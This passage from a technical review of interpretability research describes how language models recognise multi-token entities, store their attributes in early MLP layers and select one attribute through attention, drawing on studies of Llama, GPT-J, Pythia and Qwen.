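Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, propose that language models have an inner lexicon, a store of whole words that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes real words from nonwords, which they made by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words while keeping word endings at the end. A classifier given only the last token's vector could barely tell the two groups apart in the first few layers, but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. With the second-to-last token's vector, it reached only 61%, so the difference depends on the word being complete.

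They next tested whether the last token's vector represents the whole word. They inserted this vector into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word, but without the word itself. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full multi-token word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the word, so the lexicon may not contain every word.

An identity code would reconcile this with the erasure results. In the same model, probes could no longer read the earlier tokens from the vector, yet the model could reproduce them. The vector might specify the word "northeastern" without listing its four tokens, and later layers might supply the spelling.

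For 85% of the words they examined, Kaplan and colleagues also found an MLP output at the last token that promoted the concept of the full word. This output appeared before the word could be read from the residual stream, which suggests that the MLPs retrieve the word. Attention to the word's earlier tokens was unusually strong in layers 1 and 2 and unusually weak afterwards. So early MLPs can retrieve a word's identity from their weights without its attributes.

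### Describing a vector in words

The technique of moving a vector into a new prompt comes from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. They used it to follow the recognition of an entity from layer to layer:

1. They ran the model on a name and saved the vector at its last token after a chosen layer.
2. They wrote a second prompt with three examples of an entity followed by a short description, ending with the placeholder "x".
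3. They ran the model on this prompt and replaced the vector at "x" with the saved one, at the same layer.
4. They let the model continue, so that it wrote a description of whatever the vector represented.

The second prompt doesn't contain the name, so the model can describe the entity only from the saved vector. The table shows the results for "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer chat model based on LLaMA.

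| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates, marriage and humanitarian work |

The vector first represents only "Wales", then a title, and finally a person, as attention brings in words from further back. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test on 200 popular and 200 rare entities, comparing the descriptions with Wikipedia. Similarity was much lower for rare entities. It increased over roughly the first five layers and then slowly declined. The decline may be a side effect of the method, since later words in the description can still attend to traces of the original "x" in the lower layers.

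The experiment gives a better indication of when the vector contains enough information to identify Diana than of when it contains her attributes. After the researchers insert the vector, it passes through the other 34 layers, which can add information, as the paper acknowledges. If the vector at layer 6 contained only Diana's identity, later MLPs could supply her dates and her marriage.

### Reading attributes with a linear map

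A method that gives the model less opportunity to look up missing facts would be better evidence that the vector contains attributes. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replaced everything the model does after a chosen layer with one simple formula for each relation:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject representation and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject, so they must map both "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" and "Cat Stevens" to "guitar". The factor β strengthens the effect of the subject, which W alone underestimates.

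W is the average of the model's Jacobian over eight example subjects. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in an input change the output. The formula's faithfulness is how often its top token for a new subject matches the first token of the model's own answer.

The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and used only facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula reproduced the answer for most subjects. Its faithfulness was about 84% for capital cities and 78% for the sport an athlete plays. The same method performed much worse on the subjects' embeddings, so most of the information must come from the layers in between.

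For the sport relation, the formula worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and its faithfulness collapsed after that. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the vector then changes from describing the subject to predicting the next word. In support of this, faithfulness stayed high in later layers when the sport came immediately after the name, because the attribute was then also the next word.

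### Why success on new subjects matters

A simplified example with three musicians shows why the test used new subjects. In the identity code below, each person has their own number. In the attribute code, the first number means "trumpet", the second means "guitar", and the third stands for everything else.

| Musician | Identity code | Attribute code |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.2) |
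| Cat Stevens | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.7) |
| Louis Armstrong | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.4) |

Suppose we fit a linear map to Davis and Stevens. With either code, it can learn to score "trumpet" by the first number and "guitar" by the second. For Armstrong, the map gives both instruments zero under the identity code, because nothing in the examples connects the third number with an instrument. Under the attribute code, it gives "trumpet" 1 and "guitar" 0. If a linear map works on new subjects, that is therefore evidence against a pure identity code.

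However, Hernandez and colleagues derived their map from the model's later layers instead of fitting it to pairs of subjects and answers. If those layers stored facts in one large linear table, the map would include that table and could work for Armstrong even if his representation encoded only his identity. This is unlikely, because MLPs aren't linear and a neuron that responds only to Armstrong would have little effect on a Jacobian calculated for Davis, but the method doesn't rule it out.

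In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training linear probes on actual pairs of subjects and attributes. They trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest, in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For facts about people, the average score across models was 0.69 at the best layer.

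The score was already 0.44 at the embeddings, where the vector at the last token contains nothing about the rest of the name. A surname, or even its last fragment, can be a clue to a person's country or language. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from cues in the name, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is a better measure of what the layers add than 0.69 alone.

In a second test, on facts from Wikipedia that the models had learned, the probes chose the right token 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. Together with the results from the linear maps, this is strong evidence that subject representations contain attributes in a form shared between entities, but it doesn't show whether MLPs or attention put them there.

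### General properties and specific facts

The attributes that a linear map picks up may be general. A map for native language could succeed by detecting that a person is French, without any separate information about language. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations and concluded that the maps extract broad, recurring properties rather than encoding distinct relations.

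In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found something similar in OLMo-3-7B. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When they replaced the part that depends on the subject with the corresponding part from the largest-city map, the result was still correct for 12. The constant part alone gave no correct capitals. The subject part seems to bring out associations with the country in general, while the constant part favours the kind of answer that the relation requires.

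The same paper shows that one can predict whether a linear map can decode a relation, and do so without using the relation at all. Rohweder and colleagues took subject representations from the prompt "{} is known for", with a name in place of the brackets, and measured how highly the model's own answers, whether right or wrong, ranked among the subject's associations. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. Linear maps thus tend to work when the answer is already prominent among the model's associations with the subject.

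Geva and colleagues' attributes rate did not predict faithfulness. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.55 to about zero in the seven models. The rate depends only on the subject, so it can't explain why a map recovers one fact about a company but not another. This is another reason not to treat a high rate as proof that a particular fact is present, though it doesn't undermine comparisons of the rate between layers.

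Hernandez and colleagues also showed that the model uses the information their maps extract. They inverted each map to calculate how to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer. After this change, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". These edits worked for about 94% of capitals and 90% of sports. But the researchers used the vector of another subject, such as Cat Stevens, as the target of each edit, so the edit may have changed more than the instrument.

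### Relations that linear maps can't decode

GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of these answers. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness was 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for a person's father. The failures can't be due simply to each subject having a different answer, since every country also has its own capital. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

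Ghandeharioun and colleagues had more success with chief executives in the same model. They moved a company's vector into a prompt that asked for its chief executive, and the model's continuation contained the right name 47.8% of the time, averaged over the layers the vector came from, compared with 5.0% for a linear probe. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they counted a success if inserting the vector at any layer produced the right name. Even so, the gap is large, plausibly because the
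vector contains the name in a nonlinear form, or because it contains only the company's identity, which later layers use to look up the name. In the second case, the model would work like Design B for capitals and like Design A for chief executives.

Both studies of linear maps checked only the first token of the answer, which also makes some of the successes less impressive. OLMo-3-7B's answer to where a person studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without any information about which university the person attended.

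### When the model recognises the wrong entity

If recognition and retrieval are separate processes, a model should sometimes retrieve the right attributes for the wrong entity. Rohweder and colleagues found apparent cases. For the actor Barry Sobel, the strongest associations included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which they attribute to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. These words could also be associated with the surname in general. A clearer example is the star "rho01 Cnc", whose associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", because "CNC" usually stands for computerised numerical control, a way of operating machine tools.

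In these cases, the last tokens seem to have determined which entity the model recognised, despite the information earlier in the name. A factual recall test that scores answers only as right or wrong would count this as missing knowledge, even if the model would retrieve the right fact for a clearer name. Rohweder and colleagues therefore recommend checking which entity a model associates with each name before testing its factual recall.

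### The timing of recognition and retrieval

Expressed as relative depth, the evidence for recognition comes mostly from earlier layers than the evidence for attributes.

| Evidence | Model | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Split words merge into a unit | Twelve models | First 6–30% |
| The model can repeat a multi-token word from one vector | Llama-2-7B | 16–22% |
| The model can identify Diana from one vector | Vicuna 13B | 15% |
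| A linear map can read an athlete's sport | GPT-J | 25–61% |
| Trained probes read attributes best | Five models | 50–80% |

The gap is smaller than the last row suggests, because the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily where the attributes arrive. Ravfogel and colleagues found that accuracy rises gradually through the network, and the map for sports already works a quarter of the way through GPT-J. The layers may also differ from fact to fact. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* reports that how well linear decoding works varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

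The overlap in depth makes the knockout experiment in GPT-2 XL harder to interpret. In models with the same type of position encoding, merging takes five to ten layers, and the first knockout window covers layers 1 to 10. Removing those MLPs could therefore prevent the model from recognising the name, and the attributes would then disappear regardless of where the model stores them. A window starting at layer 11 would be more likely to leave recognition intact, but it would also remove MLPs from the middle layers where causal tracing effects peaked.

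## How early MLPs carry out the lookup

Knocking out early MLPs shows that recall depends on them, but doesn't show what they compute. Two studies of the inside of these layers reached different conclusions. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated five early MLPs in Pythia 2.8B that turn an athlete's name into the athlete's sport. Many neurons in several layers contribute to this lookup, and the researchers couldn't determine how the work is divided among them. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues found that changing a single early neuron is often enough to remove or restore the model's recall of facts about a famous person or place.

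### Reducing the circuit to five MLPs

The Google DeepMind team gave Pythia a completed example about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From a larger list, they kept 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The threshold limits how many athletes are included by chance, since picking one of the three sports at random would be right about a third of the time.

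The researchers then simplified the model in steps, checking how often it still picked the right sport. They counted layers from 0.

1. They replaced the upper layers with a linear readout at the last token of the name. They built it from the weights of one attention head in layer 16 and the output vectors for the three sports. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.
2. They applied the same readout to lower layers. It was right about 90% of the time after layer 6 and improved little after layer 8.
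3. They removed the text before the name, which reduced accuracy only a little.
4. They replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 upwards with their averages. This also did little damage, whereas removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. Steps 3 and 4 together left an accuracy of 85% after layer 6, or 94% with enough of the later MLPs included.
5. For names of two tokens, they also removed the MLP in layer 1 and fixed the attention weights. The input to layer 2 then became a simple sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

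Google DeepMind reports that the remaining stack of five MLPs, from layers 2 to 6, is 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes.

This comes close to measuring the attribute between the early and middle MLPs, which the original papers did not do. Layer 6 is 22% of the way through Pythia, and the readout goes straight from there to the answer, so the middle MLPs can't have supplied the sport. The attention head could in principle link each athlete's identity code to a sport, but linear probes the team trained on 80% of the athletes also worked on the other 20%, which is evidence against a pure identity code. For athletes' sports, Pythia therefore resembles Design B, in which the early MLPs write at least part of the attribute.

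MLPs in later layers (8, 11 and 13) still had a large effect on what the attention head read, and the team suspects that they amplify a sport that earlier layers have already looked up. Telling three sports apart also takes much less information than naming an athlete's team, so the result may not extend to more specific facts.

### Why a full name needs a Boolean AND

A Boolean AND is true only if all its inputs are true. The model needs something like it because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport.

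A model can't reliably identify basketball players by adding separate scores for the first name and surname. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, so each full name should score 1, for a total of 2. "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" use the same four parts, so their scores also total 2. At least one of them must then score 1 or more and be mistaken for a basketball player.

A neuron with a threshold avoids the problem. Neuron 1 in the toy MLP, for example, responded to "Beats Music" but not to "Sheet Music". Its bias was −1 because it needed two inputs. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) gives the general rule: subtract one less than the number of inputs, so a three-token name would need a bias of −2.

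If every pair of features had its own neuron, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a scheme that needs fewer. Each neuron takes input from a random group of features and activates when at least two of them are present. Averaging the activations of all the neurons whose groups contain both "Michael" and "Jordan" gives a good estimate of whether the two occur together. If few features are present at once, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as m^(2/3) for m features, instead of m².

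Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports evidence of it in the early layers of language models, where neurons that respond to many unrelated things jointly represent compound words such as "social security". The Google DeepMind team chose athletes partly because it expected models to represent their names in the same way.

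### Testing a one-step lookup

The team's simplest hypothesis, which they called single-step detokenization, was that many neurons each detect a combination of name tokens directly and then add every fact the model has learned about the matching athletes. A single neuron could do this for several athletes.

If this hypothesis were right, the five MLPs could work in parallel without using one another's outputs. The researchers cut the connections between pairs of MLPs by replacing the information passing along them with an average, but left each MLP's direct contribution to later attention heads intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because layer 2 might only transform the name tokens in some fixed way that later MLPs rely on.

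The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could state correctly. They replaced the output of each neuron in the five MLPs with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. The correlations between the effects on different facts were very low. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

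*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also found neurons in Llama-2 that specialise by type of fact. Their activity correlates with a particular relation, such as that between a company and its chief executive. Switching off more of these neurons impaired the model's recall of more facts.

Finally, the team tested whether the neurons that pass the sport on to the attention head compute the AND themselves. They used a measure called the non-linear excess:

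excess = a(both names) − a(first name only) − a(surname only) + a(neither)

Here a is the neuron's average activation. For "Michael Jordan", Michael Smith counts as "first name only" and Keith Jordan as "surname only". A neuron that only adds up evidence might have activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives an excess of 0. With activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the excess is 1, as expected for an AND.

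The researchers found that a neuron's own nonlinear function created a median of about 23% of the total excess in its output. Most of the excess was therefore already in the neuron's input, which means that earlier MLPs had begun combining the names. They warn against relying too heavily on such a complicated experiment, but its result is consistent with those of the other two.

### Testing a scrambled code

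The team's other hypothesis is that the first few MLPs hash names, and later MLPs look up the sport that goes with each hash. A hash function turns an input into a code that looks random, so even similar inputs get unrelated codes. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith would get codes with almost nothing in common. A basketball neuron could then respond to the codes for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to the code for "Michael Duncan".

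In the pure version of this hypothesis, the hashing layers contain no facts. The team tested several consequences:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Probes can't read the sport in the hashing layers, then suddenly can | Accuracy rises fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| Early MLPs respond alike to known and unknown names | Known names produce larger MLP outputs, even in layer 1 |
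| MLP outputs are no longer a sum of first-name and surname parts | Most outputs are 60% to 70% of the way to losing this structure |

The first two results rule out pure hashing, but the third supports some form of it. A mixed version, in which the early MLPs scramble the name and retrieve some information about the sport at the same time, fits all three results. However, the Google DeepMind team found this version extremely hard to falsify.

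One of their experiments shows why. They removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be expressed as a combination of the other athletes' vectors, then checked whether a neuron associated with baseball could still tell baseball players from other athletes. It did slightly better than chance, which seemed to show that the neuron looks up individual athletes. But if the vectors are noisy, this removal leaves some of what baseball players have in common, and the neuron may only have been responding to that.

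### The baseball neuron

That neuron, in layer 5, was the clearest exception to the diffuse pattern. If we pick one baseball player and one other athlete at random, its activation is higher for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with an average raised the model's prediction error for baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the neuron contributes to the answer.

Setting the output to zero raised the error to 0.559, an increase more than three times as large. The sublayer knockout in GPT-2 XL also used zeros. This comparison shows how much that choice can affect a component's apparent importance.

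The neuron partly amplifies information that is already present, because its input weights point in a similar direction to its output. When the team removed the relevant directions from its input weights, the neuron still separated baseball players from other athletes 83% of the time, so it also responds to something else about baseball players. It is also active on text that isn't about baseball, such as "External" in "External Links" and "goal" in "goalkeeping".

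### The multi-token embedding

Nanda and colleagues conclude that the early MLP layers produce a multi-token embedding, which is a single vector for a whole name, just as each token has its own embedding. A linear map can extract attributes such as the sport from this vector. The researchers believe that several MLP layers perform the lookup together, rather than a single layer or a specific set of neurons.

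They don't find it surprising that the details are hard to interpret. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help the model work out that George Brett plays baseball, so it has to memorise each case. Nothing in training favours a lookup table that people can understand. They suggest treating these layers as a black box and studying their output vectors.

Their main caveat is that they studied one task in detail and extrapolated from it to facts about other entities. Even for that task, many different arrangements of neurons could produce the same answers, because the five MLPs have about 10,000 neurons each and there are only 1,500 athletes.

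### Neurons that respond to one entity

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons tied to a particular entity, which they call entity cells. The name refers to the "grandmother cell" in neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one person. They wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", then recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. To put all neurons on the same scale, they subtracted each neuron's mean activation over 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation. Each neuron then received a stability score:

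S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Here z is the standardised activation, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about one entity. If z is 10 for one prompt and 12 for another, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 1, and the score is 121. If z is instead 10 for one and 30 for the other, the mean is higher but the score is only 40, because the response is less consistent. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

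The researchers applied this to 200 popular entities, including countries, cities, films and famous people. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for every entity except "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

To test whether a neuron mattered, they multiplied its activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, the score for recall about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed the test for a selective effect. A factor of −3 is a stronger intervention than removing the neuron (a factor of 0), because the neuron then adds three times the opposite of its usual contribution to the vector. The model may therefore lose the answer because the neuron pushes the vector away from Obama, even if the model could have recalled the answer without the neuron.

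In the opposite experiment, the researchers tried to restore an entity that the prompt didn't mention:

1. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. They replaced the vector at "X" with an average vector for entities, so that the model would treat it as an entity but not as any one in particular.
3. They activated the neuron for Obama at that position.
4. They checked whether the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions.

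The reported results cover 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. Activating the neuron belonging to the entity in question restored a correct answer for 63.3% of them. Activating a different entity's neuron did so for 1.8%, and using the average vector alone gave the same result. Activating several neurons was hardly better than activating one.

The 63.3% is probably optimistic, because the researchers tried scaling the activation by factors from 1 to 200 for each entity and kept the best one. The entities are also popular, and a less familiar name may have no such neuron.

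The effect was much weaker in other model families. In the table, recovery means that activating up to five neurons restored at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and did clearly better than the controls.

| Model | Neurons with a selective effect, out of 200 | Entities recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
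| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in OLMo, which had the second-best results, suppressing the chosen neuron also impaired recall about the control entity. However, training Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities.

### Does the score favour early layers?

Early layers may get better stability scores for reasons unrelated to storage. The prompts for an entity differ only in the words before its name. Attention adds information from these words to the vector at the name layer by layer, so activations there will tend to vary more between prompts in later layers.

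Suppose a neuron in layer 2 and another in layer 15 both respond to Obama with an average z of 10. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in layer 2 and 5 in layer 15, the early neuron scores 200 and the later one scores 20, although both respond equally strongly. Yona and colleagues point out that they ranked neurons from all 28 layers, so the method doesn't require the top neuron to be in an early layer. But it may still favor early neurons.

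Chance can also affect the ranking, because the researchers used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with z values of 3.00 and 3.01 would score about 1,800, far more than one with values of 10 and 12. Some of the hundreds of thousands of neurons will produce nearly equal values by coincidence.

These problems can't account for all the results. In the four models from other families, the same score selected neurons from a wider and generally deeper range of layers. Coincidence also wouldn't explain why suppressing a neuron impairs recall about one entity but not another. However, the 131 successes aren't separate evidence about depth, because the automated checks used to count them include whether the neuron is in an early layer. The Pythia study supports an early lookup more independently because it didn't use this score. A direct test in Qwen would be to suppress equally responsive neurons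 at every depth and compare how much recall is impaired.

### What an entity cell provides

The value vector of Obama's neuron could contain many of his attributes or only an identity code. The activation experiment can't show which, because the later layers remain active, as they do in the experiment on Diana, Princess of Wales. Freezing the later MLPs, as in the severing test, would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

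Yona and colleagues favour the second explanation, describing the neurons as access points to distributed factual circuits. As evidence, they found that the same neuron usually ranks highest when a name is misspelt, abbreviated or written in another language. For example, the neuron for Paris is the same in several scripts.

Their full list of neurons complicates this account. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Troy and Helen of Troy also share one, but suppressing it passed the test for a selective effect only for Troy. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, so these neurons may respond mainly to the final word. But Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, so some neurons may respond to a complete entity and others to a word that usually refers to one.

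### Can both accounts be right?

A single neuron can control access to facts that many other neurons store, just as deleting one index entry can make a whole file hard to find. If Obama's neuron supplies his identity, the lookup in later MLPs can still be as diffuse as it is in Pythia.

The Michael Jordan experiment is evidence against a dominant neuron for Jordan in the five MLPs tested, but not against entity cells in general. If Pythia had a neuron in those layers that gave access to everything about him, replacing its output should have affected all nine facts, and the effects would have been correlated. But the Google DeepMind team replaced activations with an average, which is a much milder change than reversing and tripling them. They also tested only layers 2 to 6, whereas many of the entity cells in Qwen are in layers 0 and 1.

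The models may also differ, as the table for Qwen and the other families suggests. Popularity is another possible explanation. A name like "Paris" occurs so often in training data that it may have its own neuron, while the names of thousands of less famous athletes share neurons. Running the same test on famous and obscure entities in one model would check this.

### How much one MLP can store

Researchers can also study storage by calculating an MLP's weights from a list of facts, so that they know exactly what it contains. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) represents each fact as a key vector and a value vector, such as those for Michael Jordan and basketball. The MLP stores the fact if its output for that key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other, which is the same rule a language model uses to choose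 its top token.

The obvious design, one neuron per fact, wastes parameters. Each neuron needs a number of parameters proportional to the length of the vector, but choosing one of V possible values takes only log₂ V bits.

Each MLP in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons and about 20.5 million weights, so storing one fact per neuron would limit it to 6,400 facts. If every weight could hold one bit, and every answer were one of the model's 50,257 tokens, the same MLP could hold up to about 1.3 million facts. This is an idealised calculation, not an estimate of what the model knows.

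A simplified construction by Dugan and colleagues shows how neurons can share the lookup. It uses a gated MLP, the type found in Qwen and Llama models, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers, one that acts as a gate and one that carries the content. In our example, the neuron for "Michael" would open its gate only when the first name is Michael. Its remaining weights would hold the answer for each surname, such as 1 for Jordan and 0 for Duncan. The neuron for "Tim" would hold the opposite values.

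With 1,000 neurons, this design can store a separate number for each of 999,000 ordered pairs, although producing a whole value vector takes several copies. The fact about Michael Jordan is stored in a single weight, and no neuron is specific to one person. Deleting the "Michael" neuron would damage recall about everyone called Michael. Experiments that remove whole neurons could therefore miss how such an MLP organises its facts.

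Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, improved on this work with a construction that stores on the order of W/log W facts in W parameters. That is the best possible rate of growth. It adds up the values of all the stored facts, each weighted by how well its key matches the input. The right key contributes the signal, and accidental matches with other keys contribute interference. For evenly spread keys and values, they derived a lower bound on the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right value and that of any wrong one:

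margin ≥ 1 − C√(F log F / (md))

Here F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the vectors, and C is a constant. More facts increase interference, and more neurons or longer vectors reduce it.

Any positive margin is enough if the MLP receives the exact key, but in a transformer the attention sublayer supplies a slightly noisy version of it. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use the stored facts reliably only when the margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues found that MLPs that stored a larger share of the facts were harder for a transformer to use. A transformer may therefore be able to use fewer facts than its MLP can store in isolation.

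These results come from one-layer transformers and synthetic tasks, and in the 2025 experiments the researchers had to remove the residual connections. They show that a single MLP could in principle do the whole lookup that Pythia spreads over five. They don't explain why training spread it out or which layers a real model should use, since any MLP that receives a distinct vector for each name could hold the table. Trained MLPs needed fewer parameters than the constructed ones for the same number of facts, so training may find a more efficient method than either construction.

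Garcia and colleagues argue that one neuron per fact can't explain how language models store facts so efficiently. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that entity cells are a general storage system, but it doesn't rule out a few hundred neurons that give access to famous names, because those would take up only a small part of the network.

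## How attention selects one attribute

In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the MLPs look up the subject's many attributes before the model processes the relation, so the model must still select one for its answer.

Meng and colleagues propose that attention copies what the MLPs recalled, but they say little about how it selects one attribute. Geva and colleagues propose that the final position first collects information about the relation, then uses it to extract the matching attribute, partly through associations in the attention heads' parameters.

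A single head can't copy the whole subject representation. In GPT-2 XL, this representation is a vector of 1,600 numbers, and each of the 25 heads in a layer can pass on only 64. A head can therefore select what information it passes on, as well as which positions it attends to.

Ravfogel and colleagues show that several arrangements would work in theory, though experiments are needed to determine which one a trained model resembles. In one, attention copies information from every position equally, and an MLP at the final position picks out the right attribute. Another has no MLP and uses one head per relation, so eight relations would need eight heads. Each head attends to the subject only when the prompt contains its relation, and passes on only the matching part of the vector. A third has only two heads per layer but needs more layers, about four for eight relations.

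### Blocking attention to the final position

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when the final position receives its information. This method sets a position's attention score to minus infinity before softmax, which makes that position's weight zero.

Suppose a head at "by" places 50% of its weight on "Music", 30% on "Beats" and 20% on the remaining words. If we block "Music", the weights become 60% on "Beats" and 40% on the rest, so knockout amplifies the other sources of information as well as removing one.

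The researchers blocked attention from the final position in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60% of its original value (for example, from 40% to 16%), with the largest effect in the middle-upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the subject's did, whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

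Part of the 60% reduction is unrelated to the subject, because GPT-style models depend heavily on the first position in a text, whatever word is there, and many prompts begin with the subject's name. When the researchers blocked attention to the rest of the subject but not to the first position, the probability fell by up to 40%. The effect still peaked at the same layers, so the evidence for its timing is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

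In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the relation's tokens in only one layer made no significant difference, which suggests that the model gathers information about the relation over several layers. Knockout can also miss indirect routes. For example, the model may already have copied information from "Music" to "owned", and the final position can then get it from "owned" without attending to the name.

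The order of arrival is consistent with the relation acting as a query, but doesn't prove that it does, because attention heads could read the same attributes from the subject's name whatever the relation is.

### Extraction events

To test whether attention delivers the answer itself, Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to each attention output at the final position. If the top token matched the model's eventual answer, they counted an extraction event:

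argmax(E a(l)) = argmax(p)

Here a(l) is the attention output of layer l at the final position, E is the output matrix, and p is the model's final probability distribution. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an event in at least one layer. The researchers calculated this rate for MLP outputs in the same way.

| Output at the final position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
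| Attention, with subject positions blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, with non-subject positions blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention promoted the answer to the top more often than the MLPs did, averaging 2.15 layers per prompt in GPT-2 XL compared with 0.38 for the MLPs. Some MLPs did this after attention had already extracted the answer, but in other cases only an MLP extracted it.

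In GPT-2 XL, 30.2% of prompts still had an extraction event when the final position couldn't attend to the subject, so an event doesn't show that the answer was extracted from the subject representation, despite the name. The model may have guessed a common answer from the relation alone, or information about the subject may have reached the final position indirectly. The measure can also miss contributions. If five layers each raise "Apple" to second place, behind five different words, their sum may put it first without any extraction event.

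### Was the attribute already there?

Attention does more than pass on the top token of the subject representation. Geva and colleagues measured the answer's rank in the subject representation at each extraction event. The average rank was 999.5, whereas the answer ranks first in the attention output by definition.

The attribute may still have been present. A rank of about 1,000 is in the top 2% of a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, where a random token would rank about 25,000th on average. The average may also hide large differences between prompts. If the answer ranked 10th in 90 of 100 prompts and 9,905th in the other ten, the average would be 999.5. An attention head reads the vector with its own parameters, so it could also pick up an attribute that the output matrix doesn't decode well.

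The result confirms that a subject representation can have a high attributes rate while the answer to the question ranks far below the top 50 tokens.

Extraction still depends on how the model processes the subject's name. When attention received early-layer versions of the subject's vectors, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Early-layer versions of the other vectors reduced it less. The rate was only 5% with raw embeddings at the non-subject positions, but it was already 59% with vectors from after the first layer. The relation's words therefore need much less processing than the name.

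### Associations in the heads' parameters

If the answer isn't prominent in the subject representation, the head may supply part of the association itself. When a head attends to a position, it multiplies the vector there by two matrices, one after the other. Their product is the value-output matrix, W_VO. For an input token t and an output token u, we can calculate

score(t → u) = (e_t W_VO) · e_u

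where e_t and e_u are the tokens' embeddings. A high score for "iPod" → "Apple" means that attending to the embedding of "iPod" would make the head promote "Apple".

For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether any head had the answer among its ten highest-scoring outputs for a token of the name. They found such a head for 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings from name to answer were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their strongest mappings covered hundreds of associations. One head linked "Finland" with "Finnish" and "Illinois" with "Chicago".

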